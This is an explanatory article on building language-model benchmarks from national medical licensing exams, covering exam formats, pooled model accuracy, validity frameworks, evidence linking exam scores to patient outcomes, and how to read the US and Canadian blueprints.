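# Using National Medical Licensing Exams as a Template for Language-Model Benchmarks

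## What licensing exams are and why language models sit them

A national medical licensing exam is a standardized test that medical students or graduates must pass before a public authority allows them to practise as doctors. A pass shows that the candidate has reached the minimum competence required, but gives an employer little indication of who will become an excellent doctor. In recent years researchers have also given questions from these exams to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models to compare them.

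Human candidates must do more than pass an exam to get a medical licence. In the United States, state medical boards issue licences, and *About Physician Licensure*, a guide from the Federation of State Medical Boards, lists their other requirements: a medical degree, at least one year of supervised training after it (residency), and the physical, mental and moral fitness to practise. Many boards run criminal background checks, and a board can call an applicant to an interview. By the time doctors hold a full licence, teachers and senior colleagues have watched them with patients for years and can assess much that a written exam measures badly, but a language model that sits the same exam has no such record.

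### The US exam and its counterparts

The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three parts, called Steps. The Federation of State Medical Boards runs it with NBME, a testing organization. According to USMLE's *2027 Bulletin of Information* (2026), Step 1 covers the basic sciences and how they apply to medicine, with about 280 multiple-choice questions in one day. Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK) has about 316 questions on the clinical science that a doctor needs to care for patients under supervision. Step 3 covers unsupervised practice, and candidates may take it only after passing the other two. It takes two days, with about 232 questions on the first day and about 180 on the second. The second day also includes 13 or 14 computer-based case simulations. In each one, the candidate has at most 10 or 20 minutes to manage a simulated patient.

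A candidate for a US medical licence answers roughly a thousand multiple-choice questions. The case simulations in Step 3 make up no more of that exam's score than of its testing time. The USMLE no longer includes its practical exam, Step 2 Clinical Skills, so candidates now take every part on a computer.

The United Kingdom kept a practical part. Its regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), requires every medical degree awarded from the academic year 2024/25 to include the Medical Licensing Assessment, which consists of an applied knowledge test and a clinical and professional skills assessment, both based on one content map. Medical Schools Council's *Medical Licensing Assessment* explains that medical schools administer it to their own students. Practical exams of this kind are usually objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs), in which candidates perform clinical tasks at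 timed stations, often with actors as patients. Only a practical exam shows whether a candidate who can choose the right question for a frightened patient on a written paper can also ask it in person.

Brazil already examines doctors with foreign diplomas through Revalida, which includes a clinical skills exam, and it is moving to require an exam for its own graduates. On 15 October 2026 the Senate approved a measure that would make passing another exam, Enamed, a condition for practising medicine, and sent it for presidential signature (Senado Notícias, *Enamed será obrigatório para exercício da medicina, aprova Senado*, 2026). The rule covers students who entered medical school on or after 19 June 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Formandos de medicina só terão registro com aprovação no Enamed, decide Senado*. In its reasons for the measure, the Presidência da República (2026) proposed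 that foreign graduates sit Enamed instead of Revalida's first stage.

The exams of China, Japan and Poland have supplied much of the non-English material for tests of models. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies. Most of those on the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examination used sets of 600 questions. Studies on the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination used between 108 and 2,436 questions. The single Polish study used 194 to 196 questions from each of three sittings of the Lekarski Egzamin Końcowy, the final medical exam.

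Spain's MIR, which also appears in this literature, selects graduates for specialty training rather than licensing them. *Evaluation of large language models in medical examinations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a residency entrance exam. A model's MIR score can show where the model would rank among candidates, but not whether it would pass a licensing exam.

### The parts of an exam question

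The written exams consist largely of single-best-answer questions, multiple-choice questions in which the exam's authors hold one option to be better than the rest. This invented example follows the usual pattern:

> A 34-year-old woman comes to the clinic because of six weeks of palpitations and heat intolerance. She has lost 5 kg although her appetite is good. Her pulse is 112 per minute and regular. She has a fine tremor of the hands, protruding eyes and an evenly enlarged, painless thyroid gland. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
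>
> A. Panic disorder
> B. Graves disease
> C. Phaeochromocytoma
> D. Subacute thyroiditis
> E. Toxic adenoma of the thyroid

The short patient case at the start is the vignette. The officially correct answer, here B, is the key, and the four wrong options are distractors. Test writers call one question, together with its options and key, an item.

A good distractor fits part of the case. Panic disorder would explain the palpitations and tremor but not the eye signs or the swollen gland. A phaeochromocytoma, a hormone-producing tumour usually in the adrenal gland, can cause a fast pulse and weight loss, but it doesn't affect the thyroid either. Subacute thyroiditis and a toxic adenoma both raise thyroid hormone levels, but the first typically makes the gland tender and the second produces a single lump. A candidate who knows only that the thyroid is overactive still has three options to choose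 from.

The last line of the vignette determines what the candidate has to do. If it were "Which receptor do the patient's antibodies activate?", the item would test knowledge of a mechanism, as in Step 1. If it were "Which drug should the doctor prescribe?", the item would test the choice of treatment. A competency category is a label for what an item requires (recalling a fact, diagnosing, choosing treatment), and a category score is the score on all the items with that label. The categories overlap, since in both variants the candidate must also recognize Graves disease before answering.

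Exam bodies publish a blueprint that specifies the topics and competencies in the exam and the share of questions each receives. The USMLE's blueprint consists of a content outline, a separate list of physician tasks and competencies, and tables of weights. No single Step covers every topic in the outline. Different candidates receive different forms of a Step, which the USMLE describes as comparable in coverage.

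The blueprint is based on a construct, the ability that a test's designers want to measure but cannot observe directly. For the USMLE, this is roughly the ability to understand and apply the medical knowledge and basic patient-centred skills on which safe care depends. A candidate's answers are evidence of that ability. Copying the questions into a benchmark does not establish whether the same answers are evidence of it when a language model gives them.

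### Why benchmark designers adopted the exams

Good medical questions are slow and expensive to write. The USMLE committees include several hundred volunteer teachers and clinicians, and at least two interdisciplinary committees review each question and revise or discard whatever no longer matches current practice. A benchmark designer who reuses finished exam questions gets the benefit of that work for free. The questions also come with answer keys, so a simple program can mark thousands of answers without a doctor. Because the exam follows a content blueprint, its questions cover a range of topics that a research group writing its own cases would struggle to match.

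The exams also have a scale that the public understands. US candidates typically need about 60% of questions correct to pass, and the exam bodies publish human candidates' results, so researchers can compare a model's percentage with both. Fixed procedures and scoring rules also help researchers compare this year's model with last year's. Wang and colleagues define a standardized exam by this consistency across times and places. Kasagga and colleagues contrast the exams with informal case vignettes and handpicked question sets, whose writers may, knowingly or not, favour what a model does well.

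Benchmarks based on licensing exams do not keep all of these advantages. Live USMLE questions are confidential, and candidates are not allowed to reconstruct them from memory. Researchers therefore use the free official samples (more than 100 for each Step), commercial or public question banks, or compilations such as MedQA, which contains exam-style questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, Siam, Varela and colleagues (2025) used all 376 official samples available to them. Committees reviewed those questions, but they did not review the question banks that imitate them. Kasagga and colleagues acknowledge that some published evaluations rely on items of unclear origin.

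### From the pass mark to the ceiling

The first version of ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-3.5, scored close to the pass mark on the US medical licensing exam without any special medical training. That result prompted more studies, and within three years research groups had tested successive models on the licensing exams of more than a dozen countries. In late 2025, two teams statistically combined the results in meta-analyses.

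Kasagga and colleagues found 41 studies published from January 2021 to 1 June 2025, with 120 evaluations of 16 models. They count ten exam systems, though their table of studies lists fourteen. Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations*, searched up to 1 February 2025, included 36 studies with 63 evaluations, and found an overall accuracy of 72%. The table gives the pooled share of correct answers for the main models, with the number of evaluations in brackets.

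| Model | Kasagga and colleagues | Nouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3% (32) | 60% (23) |
| GPT-4 | 82.7% (45) | 81% (30) |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on GPT-4 | 84.5% (3) | 79% (4) |
| Anthropic's Claude | 82.0%, Claude 3 Opus only (1) | 74%, several versions (3) |
| GPT-4o | 89.4% (12) | no separate figure |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.0% (2) | not covered |
| OpenAI's o1 | 95.4% (2) | not covered |

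Newer models have superseded every model in the table. The figures were already dated when they appeared, because the studies that Nouri and colleagues pooled all came out in 2023 and 2024, and most of the evaluations in them are of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

The agreement between the two columns on those two models is weaker confirmation than it seems, because about twenty studies are in both pools. Nouri and colleagues also include Spain's MIR and a Polish specialty exam in nuclear medicine, neither of which is a licensing exam. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and o1 rest on two evaluations each. Still, the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is more than 20 percentage points in both pools, which is too large for any of these flaws to explain.

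Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Both teams found that chance explained almost none of the variation between studies, so a pooled figure averages results from quite different tests. Kasagga and colleagues estimated the effects of model and exam together. With the model held constant, accuracy was about 8 points lower on the Chinese exam than on the US exam, 7 points lower on the Japanese one, and about 7 points higher on the German and Peruvian ones. Accuracy was lowest on the Iranian exam, nearly 15 points below the US exam, but that estimate comes from a single study with 200 questions that its researchers had translated from Persian.

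The data cannot show whether language explains this. A second analysis by the same team found similar gaps for Chinese, Japanese and German against English, but all the German-language results come from the German exam and all the Japanese ones from the Japanese exam, so the effect of the language cannot be separated from the difficulty of the exam. Results on the Taiwanese exam, which is in traditional Chinese characters, did not differ significantly from those on the US exam. This is some evidence against the simple explanation that models were weak in Chinese.

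Nouri and colleagues report a range from 62% in Polish to 77% in German and no statistically significant effect of language. Their comparison does not adjust for the model, which matters a good deal for the Polish figure because four of the six Polish evaluations used GPT-3.5, compared with two of the five German ones. In the one Polish study in their table that tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same exam, GPT-3.5 scored 50% and GPT-4 scored 78%. Scores for a single model in a single country can vary almost as much as the scores across languages. In American studies, GPT-4 scored from 78% to about 90% on different sets of questions.

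Later models scored closer to the maximum. On the official US sample questions, Siam and colleagues recorded 89% on Step 1, 93% on Step 2 CK and 84% on Step 3 for DeepSeek V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, reached at least 80% on every Step. Current models score near the ceiling on such questions, with a score of 100% in September 2026. High scores become a problem for designers who want category scores well before models reach 100%. A model that answers 95% of the 376 official sample questions correctly makes about nineteen mistakes, which leaves only one or two per category in a benchmark with a dozen competency categories.

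## Stating the claim the score must support

Whether nineteen mistakes in 376 questions are enough to work with depends on what the designer wants to conclude from the score. The first step is therefore to write that conclusion down, before collecting any questions. A benchmark built on a licensing exam invites three claims, and each commits the designer to more than the one before it:

- The performance claim: the model answers questions of this kind correctly at about the measured rate.
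- The knowledge claim: the model has the medical knowledge that the exam samples.
- The fitness claim: the model is fit for a named clinical task, such as suggesting diagnoses to an emergency doctor who has already examined the patient.

Papers on medical models do not always distinguish these claims. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, looked at the 100 most cited papers on such models from the previous five years. In 60% of them, researchers tested the models on public benchmarks made from medical exams. Conclusions in this literature range from claims that a model encodes clinical knowledge to claims that it reasons like a physician.

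Test developers have a procedure for avoiding this. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, advise medical educators to start with the intended use of a score, list every assumption that use depends on, rank the assumptions by how doubtful they are, and plan how to check the most doubtful ones. They compare this plan to a research hypothesis. After collecting the evidence, the developer writes the validity argument, which explains how the reasons and evidence connect the score to the claim. Calling a test "validated" means only that somebody collected evidence about it, and that evidence may be unfavorable.

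Their medical comparison is the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is useful for following a cancer that doctors have already diagnosed and treated. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men, because the level is often raised in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies. An exam score, like this test result, can be good evidence for one purpose and poor evidence for another.

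### The kinds of validity evidence

Most of the vocabulary comes from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what developers should investigate before they publish a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the result in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

Criterion evidence is a correlation between test scores and a separate outcome the tester cares about. The correlation shows predictive validity if the outcome comes later, and concurrent validity if both are measured at about the same time. The content of the test hardly matters here. An employer who doesn't care whether job applicants can manipulate blocks will still use a block test if it predicts good work.

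Content evidence shows that the questions are a fair sample of a defined domain. The developer defines the domain first and then samples from it systematically, as an exam body does with a blueprint. Alaa and colleagues cite an example from psychiatry, in which a researcher compared the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire, with the nine official criteria for depression at the time. The questionnaire covered six criteria well and two partly, and it left out agitation altogether. A questionnaire with such a gap could still predict a psychiatrist's diagnosis, so content evidence is necessary even when criterion evidence is good.

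Construct evidence is needed when no single outcome or list of topics fully defines the ability being tested. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition, and more correlations help to decide between them. If high scorers also seem tense to their friends and think less clearly under electric shocks, and the scores are unrelated to career aims, anxiety is the better explanation. A benchmark of diagnostic reasoning can be checked in the same way by comparing many models. Those with high scores should also do well on other measures of diagnosis, and their lead should be smaller or absent on an unrelated task such as summarizing text.

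In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that all validity evidence bears on a single question, which is what a score means and whether it justifies how people use it. On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, so a benchmark cannot be valid in itself. His framework, which the professional standards for testing adopted in 1999, sorts evidence into five sources: content, the process by which people produce and record answers, the internal structure of the test, relationships with other variables, and the consequences of testing. Cook and Hatala find that the framework gives developers too little help deciding which evidence to collect first.

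### A score of 92% in four inferences

Michael Kane, another theorist of educational measurement, dealt with the problem of priorities by tracing a score from the answer sheet to the decision through four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Dai, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Kane's argument-based validity framework*, see limitations in how this version of the framework describes each inference, but researchers in medical education commonly use it. Suppose a model answers 276 of 300 exam questions correctly, a score of 92%.

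Scoring is the inference from what the model wrote to a mark on each question. It assumes that the answer key is right, that the marking program has identified the option the model chose, and that refusals are scored defensibly. Doctors can review the key, and a researcher can check a sample of the marks by hand. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Benchmarks* that even subtle changes in the instructions can alter a model's performance. This difficulty does not arise with human candidates. The designer should publish the exact instructions and repeat the test with different wordings.

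Generalization extends the result from these 300 questions to all the questions the exam body might have asked. If the 300 were a random draw from a large pool, the model's rate on the whole pool would probably lie between 88% and 95% (a 95% confidence interval). A category score is much less certain. Answering 23 of a category's 25 questions correctly also gives 92%, but the interval runs from about 75% to 98%. Real question sets are seldom random draws, so the true uncertainty is larger. The evidence for this inference is the sampling plan, the number of questions and the consistency of results across them. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, can invalidate the inference completely, because a model that has seen the 300 questions may do worse on the rest of the pool.

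Extrapolation is the inference from exam scores to performance in practice. To support it, the designer needs evidence that models with higher exam scores also do better on real clinical work, or at least on tests that closely resemble it. A correlation with another written exam adds little support. Boulet (2019), in *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores*, discusses a study of the US exam for osteopathic doctors, in which scores on a set of subject tests explained 68% of the variation in exam scores. He calls this weak evidence, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and the two tests overlapped in content and came from the same development process. The same objection applies to a new medical benchmark supported mainly by its agreement with MedQA.

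The decision is what somebody does because of the score, such as letting the model draft treatment plans. Supporting it requires evidence about consequences, namely which mistakes the model makes, who would catch them, and how patients fare with and without the model. The 24 wrong answers matter more here than the 276 right ones. Sun and colleagues describe an early study in which GPT-4 passed the Japanese licensing exam, but the language models tested sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose. A percentage score counts those choices the same as harmless mistakes.

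The performance claim depends only on the scoring and generalization inferences. To make the knowledge claim, a designer must also show that the model can use the same facts when the wording changes or the answer options are removed. The fitness claim requires all four inferences, with evidence from the named task.

### How well exam scores predict doctors' work

Researchers have tested the extrapolation for human candidates. Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, looked back at doctors who had trained abroad and taken Step 2 CK to work in the United States. Lower scores were associated with higher mortality among the patients these doctors treated about a decade later.

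The newest US study is larger and covers all three Steps. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) analysed 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals from 2017 to 2019. The patients had a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic obstructive lung disease, and 2.7% of them died in hospital. After adjustment for patients' age and illnesses and for doctor and hospital characteristics, the odds of death were 6% lower (confidence interval 1% to 11%) for each standard deviation in the doctor's average score. At the average death rate, this is between one and two fewer deaths per thousand patients.

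The effect matters across a health system, but it gives little information about any one doctor. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death, and differences between hospitals for 12%. Doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of losing a patient than US graduates with the same score, a bigger difference than the one associated with a standard deviation in exam score. NBME, which helps run the exam, conducted the study. The data come from an earlier analysis that had found nearly the same effect, so the two results are not independent confirmation of each other.

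Canadian data allow a comparison of parts of an exam. Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues (2007), in *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints*, followed all 3,424 doctors who took the national clinical skills exam between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005 regulators had upheld 696 complaints, and 17% of the doctors had at least one. Each doctor had also taken a written exam with about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 decision problems. The decision problems focused on the points in a case where a mistake could harm the patient, and candidates wrote their answers or chose them from long menus. The table shows how many times higher the complaint rate was for a score two standard deviations lower, with 95% confidence intervals.

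| Part of the exams | All upheld complaints | Complaints about quality of care |
|---|---|---|
| Written: multiple-choice questions | 1.25 (1.03–1.50) | 1.29 (0.92–1.80) |
| Written: decision problems | 1.51 (1.25–1.84) | 1.77 (1.25–2.56) |
| Practical: communication | 1.38 (1.18–1.62) | 1.38 (1.03–1.86) |
| Practical: history and examination | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) | 1.00 (0.74–1.35) |
| Practical: problem solving | 1.02 (0.88–1.19) | 1.01 (0.76–1.33) |

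Multiple-choice questions, the format that nearly all exam-based benchmarks use, predicted complaints less well than the decision problems did, and their link with complaints about quality of care could be due to chance. Two of the three practical scores did not predict complaints, so a practical format is not enough by itself. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the decision problems did best because their writers deliberately chose points where doctors make mistakes.

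None of these studies can show that what the exam measures causes the better outcomes. Archer, Lynn and colleagues (2016) reviewed the literature for the GMC in *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*. They found correlations between exam performance and both complaints and some patient outcomes, but no causal evidence, and noted that candidates with high scores get jobs in better institutions. The Pennsylvania analysis partly accounts for this by giving every hospital its own baseline death rate. Boulet notes that candidates who fail never practise, so researchers can compare only those who passed. The true relationship may therefore be stronger than the measured one.

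### Whether the evidence carries over to models

The doctors in these studies had also met the other requirements for a licence, including supervised training, so the findings are about exam scores in people who had already learned to look after patients. Nobody has measured what the score would predict without that training.

A licensing board also relies on correlations between abilities in people, though these are weaker than one might expect. In the Canadian data, multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.36 with problem solving in the practical exam but at only 0.10 with communication. The correlation with communication was low partly because the communication score came from just three or four stations and was unreliable. Even after correction for this, the communication score correlated at 0.23 with the written exam as a whole. A doctor's knowledge is a poor predictor of how well the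 doctor talks to patients, which is a good reason to test the two separately. The correlations could be higher or lower for models, and researchers can find out only by testing many models on both.

Alaa and colleagues conclude that there is no compelling reason to assume the exams serve the same purpose for models as for people. Older theory supports this conclusion. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as a "postulated attribute of people", and the predictions attached to it are about how people with that attribute will act. Cook and Hatala hold that validity evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, setting and group for which it was collected, and they say the difference between a junior medical student and a senior resident might matter. A language model differs from a resident much more than that. In people, a high score is also a sign of other things, such as diligence and time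 spent on the wards. These may account for some of the lower mortality, and a model can reach the same score without them.

A natural reply is that a question measures knowledge no matter who answers it. A test-taker who can name the receptor that the antibodies in Graves disease activate, without guessing, has that fact in some usable form. Much of this is right, because who takes the test doesn't affect whether the questions cover the domain, and the arithmetic of sampling is the same for a person and a program. The reply is therefore enough to support the performance claim, provided that the questions are new to the model.

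The score supports the knowledge claim on one further condition, that the model got its answers from medical knowledge. Boulet lists guessing and test-taking skill among the things that can distort human scores, and exam bodies have spent decades writing questions that make both less useful. Models may have other ways of finding the option marked correct, and the benchmark designer has to test for these because the question writers had no reason to guard against them.

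The reply does not support the fitness claim, because the human studies did not show that knowledge was enough for good care. They also provide little guidance about scores near the top. On the Canadian decision problems, complaints became more frequent as scores fell from 600 to 450 (on a scale with an average of 500), but did not change systematically outside that range. If models showed a similar pattern, an improvement from 92% to 97% would not imply any benefit for patients.

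This leaves the link between models' exam scores and their clinical work unmeasured, but does not rule it out. Researchers can measure it by giving the same models both an exam and a clinical task. Alaa and colleagues made a first attempt with hospital records and found that correct exam answers only weakly predicted performance on real cases. A benchmark can also earn trust gradually. Cronbach and Meehl recall that psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence test because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgements, and later came to trust it over the teachers when the two disagreed. An exam-based benchmark could earn trust in the same way once its scores had predicted something about models outside the exam.

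Until then, a designer can defend a claim such as "Given the published instructions, the model correctly answers between 88% and 95% of new single-best-answer questions sampled according to the Step 2 CK blueprint." Readers need the blueprint to know what medical knowledge that covers.

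## Reading an exam blueprint

The Step 2 CK blueprint consists mainly of a few short tables of percentages, and the USMLE publishes similar tables for the other two Steps. A benchmark designer can copy them in an afternoon but will need longer to use them well, because several categories contain tasks that few readers would guess from the names, and because the percentages reflect a judgement about what doctors in one country need at one point in their training.

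### How exam bodies set the percentages

*A practical guide to test blueprinting* (2019) describes four stages: identifying the main areas of knowledge and skill, writing specific objectives, choosing how to test them, and deciding how much emphasis to give each area. A medical school can base the emphasis in its own exams on its timetable. Under the University of Aberdeen's *SOP Blueprinting and Question Selection*, the balance of questions reflects the time devoted to each part of the curriculum.

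A licensing exam has candidates from many schools, so its developers base its content on medical practice rather than on any one school's curriculum. Their main tool is a practice analysis, a study of what members of a profession do at work. The USMLE began one in late 2025. According to USMLE (2026), experts from a broad range of specialties met for several days to review the current content outline and task list. They finished in January 2026, and their revisions shaped a survey of licensed physicians. According to NBME's *2025/2026 Annual Transparency Report*, the study examines how often doctors perform each activity, how critical it is, and how important it is for safe care. An exam based on frequency alone would be full of sore throats and back pain and would leave out rare emergencies in which a doctor's mistake can kill.

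Exam bodies typically repeat such a study every five to ten years. NBME expected the survey results in the third quarter of 2026 and did not expect to change the blueprints that year. The percentages below could still change soon, so a designer who uses them should record the date.

The Medical Council of Canada, which runs the qualifying exam Canadian students take at the end of medical school, used a wider mix of evidence for the blueprint it approved in 2014. *A New Assessment Blueprint for the Medical Council of Canada* (Touchie, 2014) lists a national survey of doctors and the public, a report on how common each disease is in Canada, a study of how first-year residents are supervised, and a paper on the future of assessment. A group of experts used this evidence to propose a single blueprint for both people about to start residency and people ready to practise independently. For a later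 revision, the Council planned new surveys, focus groups and interviews, and again left the recommendations to an outside panel (Medical Council of Canada, *MCC Blueprint Project 2023*, 2023).

The panel is necessary because a survey doesn't produce percentages by itself. Doctors may report that they treat high blood pressure every day, but the panel still has to decide whether it deserves 3% of the exam or 6%. Public priorities also influence the exam. In June 2026 the USMLE strengthened the nutrition content of all three Steps without waiting for the practice analysis to finish. NBME connects the change with a 2024 consensus statement on what medical students should know about nutrition, and mentions that the US health department brought several organizations together in 2025 to discuss the subject.

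### Why each question has two labels

Exam bodies classify each question by its topic and by the task the candidate must perform. A committee working only from a list of topics could fill the heart disease quota with questions about the names of valves, while one working only from a list of tasks could test diagnosis entirely on heart disease.

The Medical Council of Canada classifies every question on two scales, physician activities and dimensions of care. *Study Smarter*, a guide for candidates that Santos wrote with the Council, shows how questions on one topic can fall into different categories. A question about screening for diabetes belongs to diagnosis and to illness prevention. One about the first treatment of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication, belongs to management and to acute care. If the patient cannot afford the medication and the doctor must counsel them, the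 question belongs to communication and to the psychosocial aspects of care.

The published tables give a total for each topic and each task, but not for each combination, so very different exams can match the same totals. Suppose a blueprint calls for 100 questions, split evenly between heart disease and mental illness, and also evenly between diagnosis and treatment. An exam with 25 questions in each of the four combinations fits. So does an exam with 50 questions on diagnosing heart disease and 50 on treating mental illness, although it has no questions on treating heart attacks. A model's diagnosis score on the second exam is also its heart disease score, and nobody could tell which of the two it reflects. A benchmark designer should therefore set and publish the number of questions for each combination.

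Exam bodies also control features outside the grid. The specifications in the Medical Council of Canada's *MCCQE Part I Annual Technical Report 2019* require that at least 10% of cases involve several simultaneous illnesses, that each sex make up at least 40% of patients, and that cases cover a representative sample of settings, such as rural clinics, nursing homes and home visits. Without similar rules, a benchmark could match every topic and task percentage and still consist mostly of cases about middle-aged men in emergency departments.

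### The US task weights

The table combines the current weights from USMLE's *Step 1 Exam Content*, *Step 2 CK Exam Content* and *Step 3 Exam Content*. A dash means the Step has no such category. The Step 3 ranges are the same for both days of the exam.

| Task or competency | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying foundational science concepts | 60–70% | 0% | 11–12% |
| Diagnosis, whole group | 20–25% | no group figure | 33–36% |
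| Diagnosis: history and physical examination | within the 20–25% | 0% | 5–9% |
| Diagnosis: laboratory and other tests | – | 13–17% | 9–12% |
| Diagnosis: formulating the diagnosis | within the 20–25% | 16–20% | 6–10% |
| Diagnosis: prognosis and outcome | – | 5–9% | 8–11% |
| Management, whole group | – | no group figure | 32–35% |
| Management: health maintenance and prevention | – | 5–10% | 6–11% |
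| Management: drug treatment | – | 8–12% | 9–13% |
| Management: clinical interventions | – | 6–10% | 5–9% |
| Management: mixed | – | 12–16% | 6–11% |
| Communication | 6–9% | – | 7–9%, with professionalism |
| Professionalism | – | 5–7% | within the 7–9% |
| Systems-based practice and patient safety | – | 5–7% | within the 7–9% on the first day |
| Practice-based learning | 4–6% | 3–5% | 11–13% |

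The emphasis moves from science to patient care as candidates progress. The Step 2 CK blueprint has no totals for diagnosis and management, but the parts add up to 34–46% for diagnosis and 31–48% for management, much like Step 3.

Both zeros in the Step 2 CK column have footnotes. A question labelled as patient care may also test the underlying science, so the 0% for foundational science means only that no question has science as its main label. For example, a candidate choosing a drug for a patient with failing kidneys may need to know how the body clears it. A designer who excluded every question that depends on physiology would lose much of the exam. The other zero is for history-taking and physical examination, which USMLE tests in Steps 1 and 3. A benchmark made only of Step 2 CK questions therefore has none labelled as testing what to ask a patient or what to look for, which is where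 a consultation usually starts.

"Diagnosis" covers something different in each column. In Step 1 it includes history and examination. In Step 2 CK the 16–20% covers only formulating the diagnosis, while in Step 3 the 33–36% also includes choosing tests and predicting how the illness will develop. Diagnosis scores from the three Steps are therefore not comparable, even if the questions are equally hard.

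The task list in USMLE (2020) defines each task. By its definitions, the three versions of the thyroid question in the first section count as diagnosis, foundational science and drug treatment. If the options for the same patient were a blood test, a drug, an operation and waiting, the question would count as mixed management. USMLE defines that task by the mixture of options, so the label no longer has a basis if a researcher removes them.

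### The US topic weights

Topics have their own table. USMLE combines organ systems differently in each Step, so many rows do not match exactly.

| Topic | Step 1 | Step 2 CK | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 7–11% | 6–12% | 9–11% |
| Respiratory | 11–15%, with renal | 5–10% | 8–10% |
| Renal and urinary | with respiratory | 7–13%, with reproductive | 4–6%, with male reproductive |
| Gastrointestinal | 6–10% | 5–10% | 6–8% |
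| Nervous system and special senses | 10–14%, with behavioural health | 5–10% | 8–10% |
| Behavioural health | with nervous system | 5–10% | 4–6% |
| Musculoskeletal and skin | 8–12% | 6–12% | 5–7% and 4–6% |
| Blood and immune systems | 9–13% | 5–10% | 6–8%, with multisystem |
| Multisystem disorders | 8–12% | 4–8% | with blood and immune |
| Endocrine | 12–16%, with reproductive | 3–7% | 5–7% |
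| Pregnancy and childbirth | – | 3–7% | 7–9%, with female reproductive and breast |
| Statistics, epidemiology and population health | 4–6% | 3–5% | 11–13% |
| Social sciences, including ethics and communication | 6–9% | 10–15% | 7–9% |
| Human development | 1–3% | 2–4% | 1–3% |
| Nutrition (overlaps with the other topics) | – | 15–20% | 15–20% |

Every nutrition question also counts under another topic. For example, a question about tests for poor absorption of food in chronic pancreatitis counts as both gastrointestinal and nutrition. If a designer treats the rows as separate quotas, they will add up to more than 100%.

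The statistics row has the same ranges as the practice-based learning row in the task table for all three Steps. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since USMLE defines practice-based learning as applying statistics and epidemiology, using studies in patient care, and knowing the rules of research ethics. The topic and the task largely cover the same questions, so a benchmark that reports a score for each has probably reported one result twice.

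A third classification is by medical discipline, and its categories overlap even more. In Step 2 CK, many questions belong to more than one discipline: 55–65% count as medicine, 17–27% as paediatrics, 10–20% as obstetrics and gynaecology, 10–15% as psychiatry and 5–15% as surgery. In Step 1, pathology accounts for 45–55% of questions and physiology for 30–40%.

### How Canada divides the same work

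The Canadian grid has four physician activities (assessment and diagnosis, management, communication, professional behaviours) and four dimensions of care (prevention, acute, chronic, psychosocial). Santos explains that candidates can expect more questions on diagnosis and management than on the other two activities, and more on acute and chronic care than on prevention or psychosocial matters. The grid has no separate category for basic science.

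The categories resemble the American ones, but the differences become clear when one tries to classify a particular question. The table uses the definitions in the Medical Council of Canada's *MCCQE Part I Annual Technical Report 2023–2024*, Santos's diabetes example and the USMLE task list.

| What the question asks about | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for diabetes | Management (health maintenance) | Assessment and diagnosis |
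| Reaching a treatment decision together with the patient | Communication | Management |
| Obtaining informed consent | Professionalism | Communication |

The American exam blueprint lists prevention as one of a doctor's tasks. The Canadian blueprint treats it as a kind of care, so a prevention question can also have a separate task label. Both arrangements are sensible, but if a model is bad at screening questions, the same answers would lower its management score under the American labels and its diagnosis score under the Canadian ones.

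The exams also weight disciplines differently. Santos puts each of six disciplines at about a sixth of the Canadian exam: medicine, surgery, paediatrics, psychiatry, obstetrics and gynaecology, and a combined discipline for population health, ethics, law and the organization of health care. Medicine has many more listed topics than obstetrics and gynaecology but about the same share of the exam. More than half of Step 2 CK questions count as medicine.

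### Content that belongs to one country

The combined Canadian discipline includes Indigenous health, health and the climate crisis, the legal system, negligence and anti-oppressive health care. The US task list includes Good Samaritan laws, which protect people who help in an emergency, and the rules for admitting a patient to hospital against their will. A model with extensive medical knowledge can still fail legal questions by applying another country's law.

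Brazil's Enamed gives more prominence to care outside hospitals. *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (da Silva, Roeder and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 questions that cover primary care and public health as well as internal medicine, surgery, paediatrics, and obstetrics and gynaecology. The exam follows Brazil's national guidelines, so national content extends beyond law and ethics to ordinary clinical questions. Where countries recommend different first treatments for the same infection, the keyed answer depends on which country set the exam.

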